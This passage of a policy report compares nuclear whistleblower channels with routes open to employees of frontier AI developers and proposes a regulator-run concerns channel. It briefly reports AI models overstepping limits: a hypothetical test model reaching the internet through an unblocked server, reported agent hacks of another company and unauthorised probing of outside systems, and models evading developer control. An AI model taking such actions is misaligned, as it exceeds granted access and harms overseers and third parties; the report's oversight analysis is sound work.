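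The NRC says its safety oversight is intact. Critics say the agency has fewer people and less independence from the White House. Its 2026 inspection of the work environment at Palisades was a good sign, but a single well-staffed inspection doesn't show that the NRC could do the same at several plants at once.

Hanson's dismissal may make a worker with a confidentiality agreement less confident that the commissioners will protect her name, if she thinks they are worried about their own jobs. There is no evidence that his dismissal has affected a worker's case.

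The proposed cut in hours could matter more in practice, because several steps depend on inspectors' time:

- hearing concerns from workers they meet at the plant;
- checking a technical concern on site instead of asking the company to do it;
- verifying the company's answer;
- interviewing workers during routine inspections;
- sending a special team when there are signs of a chill, and returning to see whether the repair has worked.

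Lieberman and colleagues described how these demands competed when a board decided how to follow up an allegation. The board considered the allegation's safety significance, but also whether inspectors had time to spare and when they had last examined that area. If inspectors are short of time, the board has more reason to send a concern to the company. Routine visits also help hide the fact that a worker like Lena, the mechanic in the earlier example, has reported a problem. If inspectors rarely look at the generators, her supervisor can more easily connect their visit with her reports.

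The effect on interviews could be large. Suppose the NRC had cut the 12 interviews at Saint Lucie in June 2024 by 40 percent, to seven. If a quarter of the workforce were afraid to speak and the fear were spread evenly, the chance of interviewing no one who was afraid would rise from about 3 percent to about 13 percent. The NRC could avoid this by keeping the interviews and cutting other work, so the total number of hours doesn't show how many interviews would be lost.

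A cut in inspection hours would not directly shorten retaliation investigations, which the Office of Investigations conducts, or change the Labor Department's process. A wider loss of NRC staff could still slow investigations and delay the letters workers receive.

So far there is no evidence that any of these changes has made workers less willing to contact the NRC. The fall in onsite allegations in 2025 isn't evidence of this, because it came entirely from Saint Lucie and Quad Cities. The NRC could make later effects easier to detect by publishing how many concerns it inspects itself, how many it sends to companies and how long each kind takes to close. It should start before any cut takes effect, so that workers can compare the figures from before and after.

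## Where employees of frontier AI developers can take safety concerns today

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have no US equivalent of the NRC, which licenses nuclear plants, inspects them and takes safety concerns from their workers. As of late 2026, California law protects AI developers' employees who make certain reports, the European Union runs an anonymous reporting tool, and New York's attorney general has asked AI workers for tips. Congress has not passed a bill that would protect AI workers nationwide.

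An invented case helps show what each route offers. Maya works for a large developer in San Francisco, where she tests how well unreleased models can hack into computers. The models should have no internet access during testing, but she finds that one can get online through a server nobody blocked. Her manager agrees this is a problem and wants to fix it after the next release.

### Who California protects

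The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, reports that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and only OpenAI counted as large. Others may have crossed it without saying so, and the list has probably grown since.

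The law gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a model escaping its developer's control and causing an injury, or a theft of the trained model that causes financial loss. Maya probably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a colleague who prepares training data does. LawAI thought the term could include everyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of a safety team. A court may settle this, but until then employees have to decide whether to speak up without knowing if they have this protection.

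A contractor who runs the same tests as Maya is probably not covered, although LawAI thought that someone who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Leaving contractors out is a serious gap because developers often hire them to attack models and evaluate their safety. Federal law protects contractors' employees at nuclear plants, such as the valve workers who lost their jobs at Millstone in 1997.

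### A billion dollars or 50 people

Maya also has to have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do at least one of the following:

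- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model with an open internet connection could attack another company on its own. But Maya has no good way to estimate the damage, and if it would be $20 million, the danger is too small to qualify. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked another technology company, Hugging Face (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). An employee who had warned of such an attack beforehand would have raised a sensible concern, but could have struggled to show that a billion dollars was at stake.

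LawAI worried that such a high and hard-to-calculate threshold would discourage reporting. It called the requirement of more than 50 deaths or injuries unprecedented, and noted that New York's whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person. The threshold does keep minor disputes away from a state office that is new to AI. At the NRC, staff judge how serious a concern is, so Lena, the mechanic in the earlier example, didn't have to estimate how many people the loose bolts might kill.

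### Reporting a broken promise instead

Maya may find it easier to report a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company wrote in its framework that it cuts test models off from the internet, the open connection breaks that commitment, and Maya can report it without estimating the damage.

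This route is also open to more people, because California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency or a manager. The colleague who prepares training data would therefore also be protected if they reported the broken commitment, but a contractor still wouldn't be.

The protection is weaker when the company describes its own safeguards vaguely. If the framework promises only "appropriate" isolation, Maya has much less to report. Detailed commitments give employees more grounds for a complaint and expose the company to penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

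### If the company retaliates

If the company dismisses Maya and she shows in court that her report contributed to the decision, the company must meet the same standard of proof as a nuclear employer under section 211.

SB 53 is stronger than the nuclear rules in one respect, because it lets Maya ask a judge for temporary relief. The judge should grant it if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Maya could therefore be back at work while her case continues, whereas Lena might have spent a year in the tool room waiting for the NRC's investigators.

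The fine for retaliation is small for a large AI developer, which has revenue of at least half a billion dollars. LawAI put the fine at up to $10,000, about a ninth of the $88,000 the NRC proposed for the Millstone firings in 1999. A lawsuit could cost the company much more, since Maya can seek damages and recover her lawyers' fees. But she has to be willing to sue, and her colleagues may decide it is safer not to raise concerns.

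### Anonymous reports inside the company

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports a concern gets a monthly update on the investigation and what the company has done in response. At least once a quarter, the company has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director accused in the report. Smaller frontier developers don't have to offer this process.

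Monthly updates are much more frequent than the NRC's, which normally come every 180 days. The rule about directors is also useful because it at least puts complaints in front of people who can replace the managers responsible. At Millstone, audits repeatedly went to the managers they criticized. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so the company could send Maya monthly updates for a year without blocking the server.

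The law requires only that the process be "reasonable". LawAI pointed out that a company could put its own legal team in charge of it, or even an executive who might later be the subject of a report. Millstone also had an internal concerns office, whose investigations were sometimes shallow.

Anonymity may not last, either. If four people knew about the open connection, Maya's manager can guess who reported it, and LawAI found nothing that explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the person. Maya can use the channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee who reports an honest hunch and is then identified may have no claim under SB 53.

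SB 53 requires each developer to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a posted notice or once a year in writing. It doesn't require developers to publish their policies on raising concerns, the number of reports they receive or the number they substantiate. A company's directors could see reports fall by half in a year without anyone outside the company knowing. California therefore doesn't get the ratio of internal to outside reports that the NRC used at Millstone.

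### What the Attorney General can do with a report

Maya can also go to California's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline and refers calls to the appropriate authority. If the danger is catastrophic but breaks no law, there may be no such authority. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports from developers but lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. By contrast, the NRC can inspect a faulty diesel generator the same day if it thinks the fault is dangerous enough.

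The Attorney General's office also needs people who can tell whether Maya is right. It announced that it was hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. One expert could read Maya's report and ask good questions, but checking the server would be harder because SB 53 doesn't place state inspectors inside the company.

SB 53 has few rules protecting the identity of an employee who reports a concern. The report is exempt from public records requests, but LawAI found no requirement that the Attorney General's channel be anonymous or confidential. The office can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, it must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the risk of exposing the employee's identity is not listed. The law also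 doesn't require anyone to reply to the employee.

Under SB 53, employees can report to a federal authority, but it's unclear who that includes. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* questioned whether a member of Congress would count. LawAI raised the same doubt and noted that the law doesn't explicitly protect someone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

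Employees can also go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public. These reports have to describe an incident, which usually means somebody has already been hurt or something has already been damaged. The office must review reports from developers, but it "may" review those from the public.

### A yearly total from 2027

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The information will be anonymized and combined, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or an employee's confidentiality.

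This will be much less informative than the NRC's monthly counts for each plant. The law doesn't require a figure for each company, and with so few large developers, such a figure could help a company work out who had complained. The total can leave out reports from employees who aren't covered and reports the office hasn't yet reviewed. If the first total is three, readers won't know whether three companies had one complaint each or one company had all three. They also won't know how many employees could have reported, since nobody has settled who is covered.

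### The European Union's anonymous inbox

Maya's contractor colleague has a better option in the EU. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a reporting tool run by its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open to anyone professionally connected to a provider of such models, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Eligibility depends on this connection, regardless of where the person works.

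People can report suspected violations of the AI Act. They can also report other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so they don't have to show that 50 people might die. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also made safety commitments in Europe by signing the EU's code of practice, according to METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models. The code covers model evaluation, security, internal governance and incident reporting.

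The tool's most useful feature is its secure inbox. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people can remain anonymous, upload documents, answer follow-up questions and see how their report is progressing. The NRC has no similar way to contact its anonymous callers. Through the inbox, the AI Office could ask Maya's colleague which server is open without learning who he is.

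An employee should check that he has the right form, because the European Commission also has a complaints tool for the AI Act. Users of that tool must identify themselves and give contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

The Commission commits to confidentiality, but the tool's page gives no deadline for a response and no figure for reports received. Protection from retaliation arrived later than the tool. AIWI warned that people who reported AI Act violations would have no such protection until August 2026 unless another EU law already covered the violation. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, was due to apply to the AI Act from 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

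That protection would help an engineer in Paris or Dublin but would probably do little for Maya's colleague, who works in California under a contract governed by state law. AIWI suggested that some US insiders may qualify for protection through the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. For most people in San Francisco, though, the tool is useful because it is anonymous, and they would have little legal protection if that anonymity failed.

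### New York asks for tips

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Workers can submit confidential complaints through her office's secure portal.

James also named the laws she could use, so workers have a better idea of what might happen to their reports. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists New York's data security law, the federal law against hacking and her general power to bring civil cases. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to disclose their safety measures and promptly report incidents. An open route from a test model to the internet could be relevant to several of these laws and powers, particularly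 if the model used it to get into someone else's computer.

The RAISE Act mainly imposes duties on companies, so a worker in New York would rely mostly on the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI considers that law broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that don't break any law. Maya's contractor colleague would therefore be better off in New York City than in San Francisco, even though California has special protections for AI workers.

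### A federal bill in its last weeks

A federal law would remove some of these differences between states. On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) with bipartisan support. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

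The bill would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and violations. A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or hack AI technology, or let a foreign entity acquire it. A violation includes breaking federal law or failing to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety. Maya's complaint would fit this bill much better than SB 53, because her manager knows about the open connection and has put off fixing it.

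Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), an employee could take a safety concern to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. If the company retaliated, the employee could get their job back with double the back pay owed, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial guide to the bill. The bill's sponsors also want to address restrictive contracts. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, blames severance and nondisclosure agreements for a chilling effect on current and former employees.

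The bill has not advanced since its introduction, despite a letter of support from 22 groups to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects, but The Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. Unless Congress passes it before the new session starts in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so Grassley will probably lose his chairmanship. The bill could still advance because it has Democratic cosponsors.

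Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken the state laws. It sets safety duties for developers and, according to one sponsor's office, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It's uncertain whether it would also replace SB 53's whistleblower sections, which are in California's Labor Code. Lau and colleagues later cited a Politico report that one sponsor was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the bill.

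### Two million dollars for the right to speak

The evidence that AI employees hold back concerns begins with a 2024 dispute at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage it. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

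In this case, one employee was willing to give up a sum almost 200 times California's maximum fine for retaliation, but that is a poor guide to what most people would do. A colleague with a mortgage could have signed the agreement, which would have kept the public from finding out why.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they protect reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks the signatories feared weren't yet illegal.

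SB 53 partly addresses both complaints. Developers may no longer use a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, even if the danger breaks no law. But an agreement that only prevents public criticism, the kind Kokotajlo refused to sign, could still be enforceable. The law also refers to employees without mentioning former ones, so it is less clear whether it protects someone who signs severance terms when leaving.

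### A disputed dismissal in January 2026

Retaliation is as hard to prove at an AI company as it was at Millstone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to these concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

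According to Sayidali and colleagues, she lost her job soon after raising concerns. Under the NRC's four-part test, the remaining question would be whether those concerns were part of the reason. The timing suggests they may have been, but an employer also has to be able to investigate a discrimination complaint against someone who has recently objected to a product. Outsiders cannot tell which account is correct.

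Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection for whistleblowers, argue that the remaining staff take this uncertainty as a warning. They are right, whatever the reason for the dismissal. The NRC advises plant managers on how such decisions look to colleagues, but SB 53 contains no similar advice.

SB 53's special protections probably wouldn't apply to her objections either, because harm to children can be grave without involving a weapon, an autonomous crime or a model that evades control. Unless the launch would have broken a law, California law may not have protected her for reporting her concerns.

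### Dissent and hazards are different things

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in public posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". WLRN also quoted his warning that AI could "kill us all in a decade".

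Coxon disagreed with what the companies were trying to do. His argument deserves an answer, but an inspector couldn't substantiate it by visiting Anthropic, and the company couldn't resolve it by repairing equipment. Similarly, a nuclear engineer who thinks the country should close its reactors may be right, but she isn't reporting a fault. A channel for reporting faults wouldn't have helped Coxon much, because he wanted to persuade the public.

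A report later that month described something closer to a nuclear safety concern. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI staff had warned of poor supervision during model tests, and that executives had brushed them off to avoid delaying releases. An investigator could check these warnings by reading the test procedures and finding out who monitored the models and what happened when one misbehaved. AI companies also disclosed several cases that month in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. Lau and colleagues don't say whether the employees had warned about those particular tests.

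If the Times was right, these employees told their managers about their concerns, but the managers had a schedule to keep and nobody acted. A nuclear plant where this happened would fall short of a safety-conscious work environment. People who see their colleagues ignored may stop reporting even if nobody is punished, so it is more important to know what these employees did the next time they noticed a problem.

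The public cases don't show whether most employees of AI companies feel free to raise safety concerns. They come from a few people who resigned, signed a letter, lost a job or spoke to a reporter, and who are probably less cautious than their colleagues. An AI company could have outspoken critics and silent staff, as the Millstone nuclear plant did, or it could have a healthy workplace and a few unhappy former employees. Nobody publishes the figures that would help to tell which.

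### The routes compared

The table includes the federal bill, although it is not yet law. "Unclear" means that no firm public commitment has been established.

| Route | Who can use it | Concerns covered | Recipient | Anonymity | Answer owed | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, outside the company | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | California Attorney General or a federal authority | No guarantee | None | Yearly combined report from 2027 |
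| SB 53, inside a large developer | The same employees | The same concerns, held in good faith | The company, with quarterly reports to directors | Yes | Monthly update | None required |
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | Suspected violations of law | A government agency or a manager | No guarantee | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Any member of the public | Critical safety incidents | The office, which may review the report | No guarantee | None | Yearly combined incident report from 2027 |
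| EU AI Office tool | Anyone professionally connected to a provider | Suspected AI Act violations and other harmful practices | AI Office | Yes, with a two-way inbox | Progress updates, no stated deadline | None on the tool's page |
| New York Attorney General's portal | Workers who know of misconduct at AI companies | Dangerous or unlawful conduct | Attorney General | Confidential | Unclear | Unclear |
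| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Current and former employees, contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations and neglected dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or the employer | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

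## Designing a regulator-monitored concerns channel for AI developers

AI workers have several places to send a safety concern, but none combines a duty to respond, inspectors who can check the facts, and regular public counts of concerns. The NRC's program for nuclear workers has all three, so it is a sensible starting point. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey, describes the work on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models while they are in use, is more cautious. It cites research that found the histories of nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering each offer partial lessons for AI but no complete template.

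The nuclear model depends on conditions that AI regulators mostly lack.

| Condition | Nuclear plants | Frontier AI developers | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | The NRC can keep a reactor shut | US regulators have no licence to withhold | Attach conditions to releases, backed by fines |
| Presence on site | Resident inspectors | Assessors whom the company invites | Give government inspectors the right to enter and talk to anyone |
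| Comparison | More than 50 sites | A handful of companies | Compare each company with its own past, and pool the figures |
| Teams | Small teams within large, similar workplaces | A few people may know about a problem | Interview whole teams, and send every company the same question |
| Pay | Salary, sometimes with bonuses | Often a large share in equity | Treat loss of equity as retaliation |
| Rules | Detailed technical requirements | Few, and companies write many of them | Accept concerns about hazards as well as violations |

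### Who should receive the reports?

Maya, the hypothetical tester who found an open route from a test model to the internet, needs an office that she trusts with her name and that can get the server blocked. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommended a hotline or a designated government office. In comments to California, LawAI added that how a government handles a report may matter even more than protection from retaliation.

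LawAI thought a federal channel should naturally sit in whichever agency already collected sensitive information from frontier developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Experience handling such information is a good qualification, but Commerce has since been involved in a dispute with one of the developers. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. Commerce rescinded the controls by the end of June. An Anthropic employee could reasonably worry that the government would use her report in its next dispute with the company.

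US aviation uses another arrangement, in which NASA collects confidential reports of near misses and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules. *Beyond Training* draws on a proposal to improve the EU's AI incident reporting similarly, by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators. The aviation arrangement works well for a pilot who has made a mistake and fears for his licence. But Maya is reporting her manager's decision, and an office that only collected reports would learn about the open server without closing it.

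A better choice would be a separate intake office inside an agency with inspection powers. The office could pass a hazard to inspectors without passing on Maya's name. It would need technical staff, but according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. The office would therefore have to hire some of its staff from the companies it oversees, and should keep them off cases about their former employers for a few years.

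A nuclear plant typically has two resident inspectors, according to the television station KEYT. ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment* explains that workers can take a concern straight to them. A mechanic can therefore raise a problem with an inspector she has known for a year instead of phoning an office.

The closest equivalent at an AI company is the program OpenAI announced in November 2026, in which staff from four outside organizations work as "embedded assessors". If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches assessors from one of the four, Apollo Research, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations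 seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

OpenAI set up the program to examine technical claims about its models, so judging it as a complaints office would be unfair. Still, Maya could not use it without alerting her employer. Government inspectors would need to work on site at the company and have the right to talk to anyone in private.

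There is some evidence that AI workers would use such a channel. In 2024 the company Gladstone AI wrote a report for the State Department after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some employees shared concerns about weak containment and poor security, which the report included without naming them or their companies. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* quotes Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, as saying the project had become "a de-facto clearing house" for worried researchers. Gladstone could publish their concerns but had no power to inspect the companies.

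### Employees, contractors and outside testers

A designer should decide separately who may report, who gets legal protection and whose reports enter the counts.

Anyone should be able to report, because opening a phone line to contractors as well as employees costs little. Protecting the people who report is more expensive, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that covering contractors and third parties may force developers to build extra reporting channels and legal frameworks. But a narrow law can leave out the people who see the hazard. The NRC expects contractors, subcontractors, vendors and suppliers to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, and LawAI argued that AI laws should protect independent testers too.

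Sayidali and colleagues pointed out that many testers are unpaid and depend on access that the company controls. If an academic finds an embarrassing flaw, the company can suspend her account even though it can't fire her. The law should treat such a suspension as retaliation unless the company can prove it would have suspended the account anyway, much like the test nuclear employers face under section 211. The company could still remove a tester who had abused the system.

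Equity needs similar treatment. Sayidali and colleagues explain that employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares except in sales the company arranges. They want Congress to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That provision should also cover leaving someone out of a share sale, because Maya's manager could punish her that way without changing her job.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before companies deploy them, recommends rewarding whistleblowers as well as protecting them. According to LawAI, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The average award, about $5 million, is more than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. But SEC awards depend on the money its cases bring in, and there is no such money when a danger breaks no law. A fund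 that replaced whistleblowers' lost equity would be easier to justify than a reward.

Rewards could also tempt workers to go straight to the regulator, though the SEC's experience is fairly reassuring. Three-quarters of its award recipients first tried to resolve the problem internally, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

The rule for counting reports should be stricter than the rule for the phone line. The NRC assumes that anonymous callers work at the plant, which is reasonable when the call is about a particular valve. But AI models have millions of users, and many of them would use an anonymous web form. The regulator should count an anonymous report as coming from an insider only if it includes something an outsider probably wouldn't know, such as the name of an internal test.

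### Concerns that break no rule

An AI inspector will often have only the promises of Maya's company to judge her server against, whereas an NRC inspector can compare a loose bolt with a specification.

Accepting only reports of violations would be simplest, but the channel would then miss many hazards. LawAI gave the example of tests showing that a model could help terrorists use conventional explosives. That danger might not involve a violation of any law, and it fell outside the catastrophic risks listed in the draft of California's SB 53. LawAI preferred the standard in Illinois's whistleblower law, which protects an employee who believes in good faith that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees or the public. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has had a similar test for decades, and that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may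 speak.

This is a good standard for legal protection, but the threshold for accepting a report should be even lower. Staff should accept any report that somebody could check by reading records, running a test or talking to the people involved. Maya's report would pass, as would a claim that a manager deleted a bad test result or that nobody was watching a model overnight. "The company is moving too fast" would not pass as it stands, but staff should ask what the caller has seen, because a general worry often starts with something specific.

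The channel should also accept reports of near misses. According to *Beyond Training*, aviation regulators accept that some failures will happen but invest heavily in learning from each one. If a test model gets online and does nothing harmful, the regulator should still want to know how it got access.

Staff are likely to close awkward reports on the grounds that no rule forbids the conduct. To prevent this, every closure letter should state whether the reported facts were true and, separately, whether the conduct broke a rule. If the regulator keeps confirming the same hazard, it has a good case for writing a rule about it.

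### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Maya's evidence includes the server's address and the results of the hacking tests. The results would interest her company's rivals, as well as a hostile government, which would also want the address.

Federal law gives her some protection. According to LawAI, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the open server breaks no law, she may not be protected. A new law should extend this immunity to people who report dangers that aren't illegal.

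Legal protection shouldn't cover every disclosure to every recipient. LawAI warned that if it did, a developer could get a rival's secrets by hiring one of its researchers, and that publishing a dangerous capability could help others copy it. One answer is to protect only reports to a secure government office, but if the office ignored an employee's report, she would have no other protected way to raise it. A second official recipient, such as a congressional committee with suitable staff, could take over if the office hasn't answered her after 30 days.

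The safest arrangement would keep most secrets out of the regulator's office. Maya would tell an inspector which logs to read, and the inspector would read them at the company. This works only if the inspector has a legal right to see them.

Some details need to reach other developers, who may have the same fault. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers disclose safety-critical information to the government and to each other, with independent experts advising both. A regulator could similarly share a confirmed concern with other developers, after removing anything that would identify the company or the worker.

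Confidentiality agreements can stop employees from reporting concerns at all. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the GAO, Congress's audit office, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. An SEC rule makes it a violation to impose a silencing agreement, whether or not anyone stays silent. One case in fiscal 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. An AI regulator needs the same power, and contracts should state on the first page that employees may contact the regulator.

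### When to tell the company

The NRC prefers to send many concerns to the plant, but it makes exceptions when the details would identify the worker who raised them. At AI developers those exceptions would be normal, because so few people may know about a given problem.

The default should therefore be the opposite of the NRC's. The regulator would not refer a concern to the company without the worker's agreement, except in an emergency. This would delay repairs, because the company can't fix a fault it doesn't know about.

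The regulator could ask every developer to list all the internet connections in its test environments. This would be a heavy demand to make of 50 nuclear plants, but it is manageable for four or five companies. Maya's company would find the server while preparing its answer and would have no proof that anyone had complained. The regulator would have to send some of these questions on a schedule, because if it sent them only after complaints, companies would soon learn to look for a complainant whenever a question arrived.

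The NRC's review board has 30 days to meet, which is too slow for a company that may release a model in that time. Staff should assess each AI concern within a couple of working days. If a model may already be outside the company's control, they should call the company's head of security the same day, bypassing Maya's manager. They should tell Maya about this exception before she gives any details.

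### Publishing counts for a handful of companies

The NRC withholds most small employers' allegation counts to protect workers' identities, but it publishes them for six facilities that make or process nuclear fuel. These fuel facilities resemble frontier AI developers more closely than the reactors do. None of the six had more than five onsite allegations in any year from 2020 to 2024, and the NRC concluded that none had enough to show a trend.

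Together, the six facilities had 5 allegations in 2020, 8 in 2021, 7 in 2022, and 15 in each of the next two years. The total tripled without any single facility standing out. Allegations rose across the nuclear industry over the same period, so fuel workers may have had no special problem. The NRC could still have asked what had changed, but the separate counts gave it no reason to.

An AI regulator should publish the total number of outside concerns across all companies every quarter, along with the share it substantiated and the time it took to close them. It should keep each company's count confidential, at least for a few years. This would protect workers and take some pressure off the companies. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has an obvious reason to dislike headlines about its safety complaints, and might try to discourage further ones.

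A yearly count of the concerns that employees raise inside the company is easier to publish. The company already knows about these concerns, and there are more of them, so the count exposes nobody new. Each developer should publish it alongside the number of people who could have used the channel. A company might respond by recording fewer concerns, so inspectors would have to check a sample of emails and problem reports for concerns it left out.

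### Four developers, two years

Suppose a regulator oversees four AI developers. The companies, their figures and the events in this example are invented.

| Developer | Outside concerns, year 1 | Outside concerns, year 2 | Internal concerns, year 1 | Internal concerns, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 18 | 17 |
| D | 14 | 1 | 21 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 4 | 66 | 64 |

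The regulator borrows the NRC's screening rule. In year 1 the median is 3, so the highest threshold, 4.5 times the median, is 13.5. Developer D exceeds it and gets a visit. In year 2 the median is 1 and the lowest threshold is 2.25. No developer exceeds it, so the regulator makes no visits.

Between the two years, all four companies changed their confidentiality terms. Anyone who discloses test results without permission now loses unvested equity. An annex exempts disclosures to regulators, but hardly anyone has read it.

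Comparing each developer with its own past would flag D. If nothing had changed and D's 15 concerns had fallen at random across the two years, the second year would have had one concern or none only about once in 2,000 times. The comparison doesn't help with C, because a fall from 3 to 1 would happen by chance about 31 percent of the time. D's fall could also have an innocent cause, since perhaps most of its 14 concerns were about one rushed release and the company fixed the problem.

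The pooled total fell from 22 to 4, and a fall at least that large would happen by chance less than once in 3,000 times. D accounts for most of the fall. Without D, the total fell from 8 to 3, and a fall at least that large would happen by chance about 11 percent of the time. This would give a careful regulator reason to ask questions at A, B and C, but it couldn't yet claim to have found anything.

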